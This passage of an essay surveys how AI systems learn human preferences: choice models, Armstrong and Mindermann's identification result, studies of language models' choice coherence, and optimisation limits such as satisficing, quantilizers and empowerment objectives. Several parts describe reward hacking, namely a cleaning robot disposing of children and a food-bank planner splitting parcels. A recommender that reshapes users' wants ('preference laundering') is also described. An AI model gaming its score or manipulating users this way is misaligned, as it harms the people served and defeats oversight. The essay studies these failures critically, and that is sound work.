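Here P(*c*) is the probability of choosing option *c*, *U*(*c*) is its expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. Suppose Nora can have a mango or an apple, and the mango is worth 1 unit more to her. If β is 0, she takes the mango 50% of the time. She takes it 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99% of the time if β is 5.

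The same rule applies to comparisons. If three out of four raters prefer answer A to answer B, and β is 1, the reward model should score A higher than B by ln 3, or about 1.1.

An AI system can infer only the product of β and the difference in utility from a person's choices, where β measures how carefully the person chooses. If Nora takes the mango 73% of the time, she may prefer it slightly and choose carefully, or prefer it strongly and choose carelessly. Engineers usually fix β in advance, which means assuming how careful she is.

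The rule also implies that the odds between two options never depend on what else is available, a condition known as Luce's choice axiom. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) lists several ways people violate it. In the best-known example, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the rule predicts that she will use each of the three a third of the time, but she would probably still drive half the time.

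### Fitting the last mango

Nora's manners are a bigger problem for the rule than the buses are. She always takes an apple when the basket holds one mango and two apples, and a mango when it holds two of each. Suppose a system observes her equally often with each basket, and assumes that every mango has one fixed utility and every apple another.

Let *r* be exp(β × (utility of a mango − utility of an apple)). The rule gives her a probability of *r*/(*r* + 2) of taking a mango from the smaller basket and 2*r*/(2*r* + 2) = *r*/(*r* + 1) from the larger one. The best fit makes what she actually did as probable as possible, so the system looks for the *r* that maximises

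2/(*r* + 2) × *r*/(*r* + 1) = 2/(*r* + 3 + 2/*r*).

This is largest when *r* = √2, which gives these predictions:

| Basket | Predicted chance of a mango | How often she takes one |
|---|---|---|
| One mango, two apples | 41% | 0% |
| Two mangoes, two apples | 59% | 100% |

The fitted model is barely better than guessing. It gives a 34% chance to her choices from one basket of each kind, compared with 33% if she had picked fruit at random. The rise from 41% to 59% comes from counting the second mango as an extra option, as the rule counted the blue bus, and not from her manners. If the engineer had treated "a mango" and "an apple" as the only two options in each basket, the best fit would have predicted 50% for both baskets.

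Observing more dinners doesn't help the system if the mix of baskets stays the same, and a different mix can make its predictions worse. If three-quarters of the baskets had two mangoes, *r* would be about 3.6 and the system would predict that Nora takes the last mango 65% of the time. Its estimate of how much she likes mangoes would depend on how often her hosts buy a second one.

An engineer can repair the model by adding a feature called "last mango". With the same values as before (10 for a mango, 6 for an apple and a deduction of 5 for the last mango) and β at 5, the model predicts that she will take the last mango about once in 300 dinners and virtually always take a mango from the larger basket.

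But somebody has to think of the feature. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) describes a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, which could earn its reward by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. A designer can add constraints to prevent this, but has to check them again when the family gets a parakeet or has a baby.

The engineer could instead give the system hundreds of features and let it find the right one. But "last mango" and "fewer than four pieces of fruit" fit Nora's choices equally well. They lead to different predictions about a basket of one mango and three apples, so without data on what she takes from such a basket, the system has no evidence favouring one over the other. Most people would guess the right answer because they know about manners.

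### Promises, hard choices and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the trouble goes beyond missing features. A standard reward function scores one step at a time, and the value of a whole course of events is the sum of the scores:

*U* = *R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *s* is the situation at each step and *a* is what the person does. Suppose Omar asks to borrow Nora's car on Friday. If the description of the situation covers only Friday, lending him the car gets the same score whether or not she promised it to him on Monday. The engineer can add "Nora has promised Omar the car" to the description, but would have to foresee every kind of past event that might matter.

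A utility function over whole histories can easily represent promises, but it is too flexible to learn without further restrictions. If Nora buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else fits her purchases perfectly but is useless for predicting what she will buy next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend more structured descriptions, such as temporal logic, which can directly express that one event must follow another.

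Giving each option a single number also hides incomplete preferences. In one example, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Suppose she can't rank the two, and says "stay" half the time when asked. The exponential rule then assigns both options equal utility. An adviser program that maximised these utilities would tell her to move if the plane ticket became $10 cheaper, although $10 doesn't settle the question for her.

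The program could instead give each option a range of values. If staying is worth between 40 and 60 and moving is worth between 45 and 65, the ranges still overlap after adding 1 to either option, so the program can report that it has no recommendation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deepest objection is that people construct preferences from reasons. Nora leaves the last mango because taking it would be rude. Anyone who knows her reason can predict that she will also leave the last slice of cake, and that she will eat the mango once everyone else has gone home. A utility assigned to "last mango" supports neither prediction. They therefore suggest modelling people as judging the options by separate standards, such as taste and politeness, then combining these judgements where they can before deciding.

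They also think language models may learn roughly what words like "helpful" mean from how people use them. If a model has learned "rude" this way, it could use what thousands of people have written about manners to supply the missing feature. It would still have to find out how much Nora cares about being polite.

The argument about reasons is close to Sen's complaint that one ranking can't capture everything that motivates a person. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Sen's work on adaptive preferences, not *Rational Fools*, and take much of their account of reasons from other philosophers, including Anderson. They cite Simon for evidence that people satisfice.

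### Separating wants from mistakes

A system can also infer the wrong preferences from someone who satisfices. Nora took the archive job without seeing the museum's advertisement. A system that assumes she compared all the vacancies will conclude that she probably prefers the archive to the museum. To avoid this error, it has to work out how she chooses as well as what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't reveal both. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour. The system sees only the result, *p*(*R*). Here are five explanations of Nora's behaviour with the fruit:

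| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Mangoes, and to be polite | Sensibly |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habit |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | As badly as possible |
| To avoid mangoes, and to be rude | By reliably doing the opposite of what would suit her |

All five explanations predict the same choice from every basket, so watching her for longer can't rule any of them out. But the explanation a robot uses can affect how it helps her. If it used the fifth, it would hand her the last mango from the smaller basket and an apple from the larger one.

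Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably lead to the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the planner. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Nora's behaviour, and the second, third and fourth contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The fifth is hardly longer than the first, since it only reverses the wants and the planner.

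The first explanation is probably longer than the middle three, because it must specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what these people wanted would have to separate the error from the real value in every price. This part of the argument is informal, but even without it, choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

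Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is making a mistake. The paper compares the problem to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. It cites neither Sen nor Simon, so its proof gives some independent support to Sen's claim that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the chooser's aims.

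Some researchers have since written known biases into the model, which works only if they include the biases that matter. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed learning people's biases along with their preferences, but a system can do this only if it starts with some assumptions about the errors people make.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume resource rationality, meaning that people make good use of limited time and attention. A system could then reject the idea that Nora skilfully gets what she least wants. If its data showed that she had read only two advertisements, it would not treat her choice of the archive as evidence against the museum. They say this may avoid the identification problem. If it does, that is because resource rationality is itself a normative assumption, so the proof still stands. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of the idea and thought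 it extremely difficult to carry out.

### Which wants should count?

Even a system that could identify every mistake would have to decide which of Nora's remaining wants to serve. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that preferences mix people's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts her career ahead of her friends makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of what her parents will say. A preference ordering also leaves out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste, although each group has arguments that the other could answer.

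Edelman and colleagues cite Sen's *Rational Fools* and an earlier paper of his, as well as Anderson's commentary. Oddly, they list Simon's 1955 paper, alongside von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, among works that model agents with utility functions or preference relations. Simon's paper does assign payoffs to outcomes, but he wrote it to offer an alternative to maximising.

Economists reply that the preferences can be filtered first, for example by ignoring choices that people make while addicted or by estimating what they would choose if they were better informed. Edelman and colleagues answer that the preferences themselves don't show what counts as addiction or as adequate information. They are right, and Armstrong and Mindermann made much the same point about mistakes.

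Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record people's reasons and how their values fit together. In one version, a language model interviews people about a hard question, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, and records answers such as being supportive rather than slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". This gives a system more information than a ranking would. But somebody still has to decide which answers express values and which are slogans, so this method needs outside judgements too. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

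### When the system changes what people want

So far Nora's preferences have stayed the same while the system studied them. Suppose instead that a video service can change them. It recommends one video each evening and earns a point if she clicks on it. At first she clicks on 60% of the documentaries it recommends and 40% of the short clips, but a month of nothing but clips would raise her click rate for clips to 80%. If the service recommends documentaries all year, it earns an average of 0.6 points an evening. If it recommends clips, it earns 0.4 in the first month and 0.8 after that, which averages about 0.77 over the year. A system that maximises clicks over the year will therefore show her clips, and by February her clicks will indicate that she prefers them.

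*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system's own objective ends up recorded as the user's wish. The paper favours systems that learn each person's preferences, but warns that they would also be better at manipulating people. Ruan, who builds on the capability approach, concludes that revealed preferences are then not always independent evidence of welfare.

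Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, goes further and claims that satisfying an induced preference isn't equivalent in welfare to satisfying one the person formed themselves. Perrier draws explicitly on Sen's work on liberty and capabilities, and makes welfare depend on a person's rights and the conditions in which they choose, as well as on what they consume. The claim needs some qualification, because Nora came to love concerts after a friend took her to one, and few people would say that this makes her enjoyment worth less. Whether the influence matters seems to depend on how it worked, including whether she could notice and resist it.

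In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that any system people use heavily will influence what they want, and propose limits on that influence. One limit compares the person's expected preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as a less intrusive service. Suppose Nora would have kept spending 30% of her viewing time on clips, but the service raises this to 33%, 36% and 39% in successive weeks. The gaps are 3, 6 and 9 points, for a total of 18. Kanwal and Tran would cap both the gap at any one time and the total. If the cap on the gap were 5 points, the service would exceed it in the second week.

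They also want people to endorse the outcome in retrospect. Endorsement alone wouldn't be enough, because a system that changed Nora thoroughly would also change her verdict. Judging the outcome by her earlier preferences doesn't work well either, since they could rule out changes she would be glad of. In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues considered requiring a system's influence to be at least as good as inaction, judged by every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test and very little else may pass it, so the system would often do nothing.

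The paper reports no experiment. The limits it proposes depend on what Nora would have wanted without the service, which nobody observes, and the right baseline varies. For a teaching program, it might be a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about. For someone with an addiction, preserving existing preferences could be the wrong aim. Kanwal and Tran call their limits "meta-preferences", which sounds like Sen's meta-rankings, but they cite neither Sen nor Simon. They take the term from researchers who study AI and preference change, and their evidence that preferences change comes largely from psychology.

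### Why preference training works anyway

A defender of preference learning can accept most of these examples as problems to fix. Engineers can add features that a model lacks, or start from a language model that already captures something about manners. They can model people's systematic errors. They can also use separate reward models to score honesty, politeness and brevity, and weight the scores differently for a legal question and a birthday message. Each of these improvements needs human judgement, but so does every other way of finding out what people want.

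The defender can also say that training on human comparisons has worked well enough that developers have extended it from simple control problems to robots and large language models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and explain it well. Raters usually judge how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is truthful or harmful, rather than which answer would make their own lives go best. People can often make such judgements without resolving deep conflicts between their values, just as they can weigh price against quality in a supermarket. A single score may then be accurate enough for the task, even if none could describe everything the rater cares about.

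On this view, it is a mistake to call the result a human utility function, because it summarises many people's answers to a particular question and can differ from what any of them thinks. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. If a reward model is trained on equally many comparisons of each pair, with no record of who made them, its scores rank the answers by how many comparisons each one wins. Counting each rater's comparison of each pair once, A wins 6, B wins 7 and C wins 2. The model therefore ranks B first, A second and C third, although most of the raters put A first and none of them chose that order.

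## Should AI systems be built to maximise at all?

Developers could let an AI system settle for a high enough score from a reward model instead of training it to get the highest possible one, or they could give it a different kind of objective. This choice would matter less if every sufficiently capable system ended up maximising a utility function anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that AI safety researchers have traditionally assumed advanced systems will do this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption, and argue that developers can build useful tools whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't combine into one utility function. Current language models provide some evidence on whether capable systems tend to maximise.

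### How language models choose

No real decision-maker satisfies the axioms of expected utility perfectly, so *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely choices follow them. The measure, α, works like β in the exponential rule that engineers use to infer rewards, so an agent with a higher α picks the better option more reliably. When two options differ by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, an agent with an α of 110 picks the better one 90% of the time, and an agent with an α of 52 picks it 74% of the time.

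Helzner tried this on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best models. In one task they chose which insurance claim to send for investigation, and in the other they chose between gambles on urns, some with unclear contents. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. GPT-4o's α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to about 52 at the highest on the urns, and it also fell on the insurance claims. Claude's α showed no clear trend in either task. But its insurance test was too imprecise to detect even a decline as steep as GPT-4o's, so the two models may not really differ.

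Helzner warns against treating α as a general score for rationality. The choices reveal little about a model's beliefs and utilities. A model that avoids urns with unclear contents may be departing from expected utility maximisation, or it may be maximising expected utility with pessimistic beliefs about those urns.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, gave newer models simpler gambles. Each model chose between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 switched to the fixed amount at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at about 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5. The gamble was worth 10 tokens on average and the fixed amounts went up in whole tokens, so a model that compared averages would also switch at about 9.5. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two small models.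 GPT-4o mini took gambles that were worth less on average than the sure option 54% of the time, and GPT-5 nano took them 0.2% of the time.

Maximising the average number of tokens isn't the same as maximising expected utility, though. Claude Opus 5 turned down many gambles that other leading models accepted. In the role of a pension fund manager, it chose a certain return of 6% over an even chance of 12% or 2%, and wrote that a shortfall would do more harm than a surplus would do good. If returns of 2%, 6% and 12% have utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1, the gamble is worth 0.5 and the certain return 0.7, so Opus 5's choice also maximises expected utility. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that the model's written explanation may not be the real cause of its choice.

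Gambles over tokens have an obvious numerical answer, but researchers disagree about how coherent models' preferences are when a choice has no such answer. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that models' stated preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in 20 models that had to start work on the tasks they chose. When choosing which questions to answer, more capable models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A (correlation −0.67). For job tasks, the trend was weak and statistically uncertain once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed.

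*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a harder test. It rewrote each of 100 outcomes in seven versions, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed, and within the GPT-5.4 family the mid-sized model did better than the largest. The test is strict because one extra loss in 20 trials is enough to fail a sequence. But when the models compared the versions directly, they put them in the right order about 97% of the time, so they could tell which was better and still didn't choose accordingly.

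One explanation is that a model contains several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models whom a runaway car should hit. One model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. No single ranking fits these choices, however much random error one adds. A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a cycle, just as voters with consistent rankings can produce an inconsistent majority, and mixtures often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. The rankings needn't represent different values, however. When one model was asked which of two cities had more people, a question with a right answer, its answers fitted a mixture of nearly five rankings.

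A utility function that predicts a model's choices may be a poor guide to what the model will do in other settings. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven models' choices between outcomes, and these functions correctly predicted 94% of further choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, close to chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece 77% of the time, so they had room to improve. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they wrote worse when it promised to fund something harmful.

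Newer models increasingly compare averages when a problem supplies the numbers, but Opus 5, a leading model, behaves differently. These results therefore don't suggest that developers will get a utility maximiser whatever they do.

### Stopping at good enough

Suppose a food bank asks an AI system to plan its deliveries and scores each plan by the number of parcels delivered. The food bank really wants as many households as possible to have enough to eat.

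| Plan | Parcels a day (the score) | Households with enough to eat |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present route | 60 | 55 |
| Take a shorter route | 80 | 70 |
| Add an evening round | 90 | 75 |
| Split every parcel into four | 240 | 15 |

A system that maximises the score will split the parcels. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a useful measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers can never fully specify what they want, and can't know in advance how hard a system can pursue a measure before the measure fails. It concludes that general-purpose AI systems need a limit on how far they optimise.

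One such limit, satisficing, comes from Simon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, lists satisficing agents as one way to limit optimisation. If the food bank's system has a target of 75 parcels and considers the plans in the order the table lists them, it chooses the shorter route and stops looking. Five fewer households have enough to eat than with an evening round, but 55 more than if it had split the parcels.

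But splitting the parcels also meets the target, so the system will choose that plan if it considers it first. A target rules out plans with low scores, but a harmful plan can score highly. A target also doesn't help if the system tries to make success as likely as possible. If the shorter route reaches 75 parcels on 95% of days and splitting does so on 99.9%, the system will split the parcels to gain the extra 4.9 percentage points. To avoid this, the system also has to accept a good enough chance of reaching the target, as in one of Simon's looser rules.

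Google DeepMind's paper also describes "quantilizers", which pick at random from the options with the highest expected values, such as the top 10%. Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans that human planners would propose is harmful. Even if every harmful plan scores in the top 10%, a quantilizer picking from that group will choose a harmful one only 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser might do so every time. Over 100 independent decisions, however, the quantilizer's chance of choosing at least one harmful plan is 63%.

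Developers can also limit how far ahead a system looks. The same paper reports that agents trained on an overseer's immediate approval, without regard to later outcomes, can avoid multi-step schemes that exploit a flawed reward. But a crude version of this training might leave agents unable to make long-term plans.

Simon's argument doesn't establish that the food bank should want a satisficer. He thought people settle for good enough because they can't find the best option. Some machine-learning programs satisfice for a similar reason. The algorithm in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) stops exploring once it finds an action above its aspiration level. It can measure how far its rewards fall below that level, but not how far they fall below those of the best possible action, which is unknown. The food bank's system, by contrast, can easily find the plan with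 the highest score. To justify stopping early, we must also assume that the score is least reliable at the top. Sen's criticisms of utility give us reason to expect any single score to leave something out, but they don't show which scores the omission will distort.

### Protecting what people are able to do

Developers could also keep the maximising and change what the system maximises. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take their inspiration from Sen's capability approach, and propose that an AI system should increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. They measure one person's power, *I*, as

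*I* = log₂ (sum of *C*² over all the person's possible goals),

where *C* is the person's chance of achieving a goal, reduced if it takes a long time. (They allow other exponents above 1 but consider 2 a natural choice.) Someone who can achieve either of two goals for certain has a power of log₂ 2 = 1. Someone who has an even chance of achieving any of four goals has a power of log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0, because squaring the chances favours reliable options over uncertain ones.

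To combine different people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those who have least:

*P* = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξ*I*) over all the people),

where ξ controls how strongly the formula favours them. Suppose ξ is 1, and Ruth, who uses a wheelchair, can reliably reach two places in town while Ben can reach 32. Then *P* is −log₂ (1/2 + 1/32), or about 0.91. A ramp that doubled Ruth's options would raise it to 1.83, but doubling Ben's options would raise it only to 0.96. Some losses are also impossible to make up for. If Ruth and Ben each had eight options and Ruth lost five of them, no number of extra options for Ben would restore *P* to its old level.

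Heitzig and Potham prove that the formula for *I* follows from seven requirements, including that a goal nobody can reach adds nothing. They also argue, by analysing simplified situations, that a system with this objective would tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They leave experiments to a companion paper.

Sen rejects counting options as a measure of freedom, whereas Heitzig and Potham's proposal counts all possible goals alike. If a designer lists eight colours of bus as separate goals, being able to choose among them gives a person a power of 3, while being able to choose between a doctor and a school gives a power of 1. Heitzig and Potham want to avoid relying on guesses about people's actual goals, which change and are hard to identify. But the designer still weighs the options by deciding which outcomes to list separately.

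More options aren't always better, either. Suppose Nora is trying to quit smoking and asks a household robot to lock away her cigarettes. Her chance of being able to smoke tonight falls from 1 to 0, and her chance of being a non-smoker next month rises from 0.3 to 0.9. Ignoring the delay, the sum of the squared chances falls from 1.09 to 0.81, so the robot would count this as a loss of power. If the designer had replaced the goal of being a non-smoker with three separate benefits of quitting, each with the same chances as that goal, the sum would have risen from 1.27 to 2.43 and the robot would have counted a gain.

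One strength of the measure is that it can allow for bounded rationality. An option that Nora could never work out how to use adds little to her power. Sen's distinction between fasting and starving also supports the basic idea, since it shows why an option can matter to someone who doesn't take it. But his work doesn't support counting all goals alike. And because the system still pursues a single score, a badly chosen list of goals could mislead it, just as the number of parcels misled the food bank's planner.

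### Roles and flourishing

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet the standards of a social role rather than satisfy anyone's preferences. Suppose a student asks a tutoring program to write his essay. Writing it would satisfy his preference, but a good tutor would help him plan the essay and let him write it. They think everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate the standards for its role, and that different systems should have different standards.

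A role, such as tutor, can work like the constraints Sen describes, by ruling out some options before the AI system chooses among the rest. His account of norms therefore supports the idea that an agent can choose sensibly without treating every rule as something to trade off, though it doesn't specify which rules a tutor should follow.

Some results from Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that language models can follow a clear rule as consistently as they compare averages. In some scenarios, a bad result had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. When the wording of these scenarios changed, the switching points of models that played safe moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a standardised scale. In scenarios that left the models to decide how much a bad result mattered, the switching points moved by 0.15 to 0.24. There were only three cases of each kind, so this is weak evidence.

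How good a role is depends on who defines it. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection turns into "engagement metrics" for a recommender system and then into "quarterly revenue". A company under pressure to raise revenue might define a good assistant as one that people can't stop using. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that users should also have a say, but this requires a way to give them one, and the parties may not agree.

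In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI systems should actively help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. Flourishing includes health, purpose, character and close relationships. They use "satisficing" for behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe", as when an assistant breaks no rules but does its users little good. They suggest that aiming at flourishing may also prevent problems such as flattery, and cite evidence that positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, can reduce psychiatric symptoms. This analogy doesn't show that AI systems would respond in the same way.

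The obvious objection is paternalism, since a company could train its assistant to push millions of people towards the company's idea of a good life. Laukkonen and colleagues take this seriously and would let users and communities choose the goals. They distinguish guidance a user has agreed to from goals experts impose. Someone who wants an assistant that simply follows instructions could have one.

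Agreement doesn't always settle what the assistant should do. Suppose Nora tells her assistant on Sunday to keep her off short videos after eleven, then asks for one at midnight on Tuesday. Sen's meta-rankings help explain why she might want the assistant to hold her to Sunday's instruction. But she may also have changed her mind for a good reason, and the assistant has to judge which is the case.

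Relying on users' choices also brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. A widow with a treatable cough who has learned to expect little might sincerely choose an assistant that never mentions doctors. Sen's work gives a reason to doubt that her choice shows what is good for her, but it does not by itself show that an AI company should decide instead. Following Sen's emphasis on opportunity, the assistant could tell her that the cough is treatable and leave the decision to her. It would still be going against her instructions because someone else judged the cough worth mentioning.
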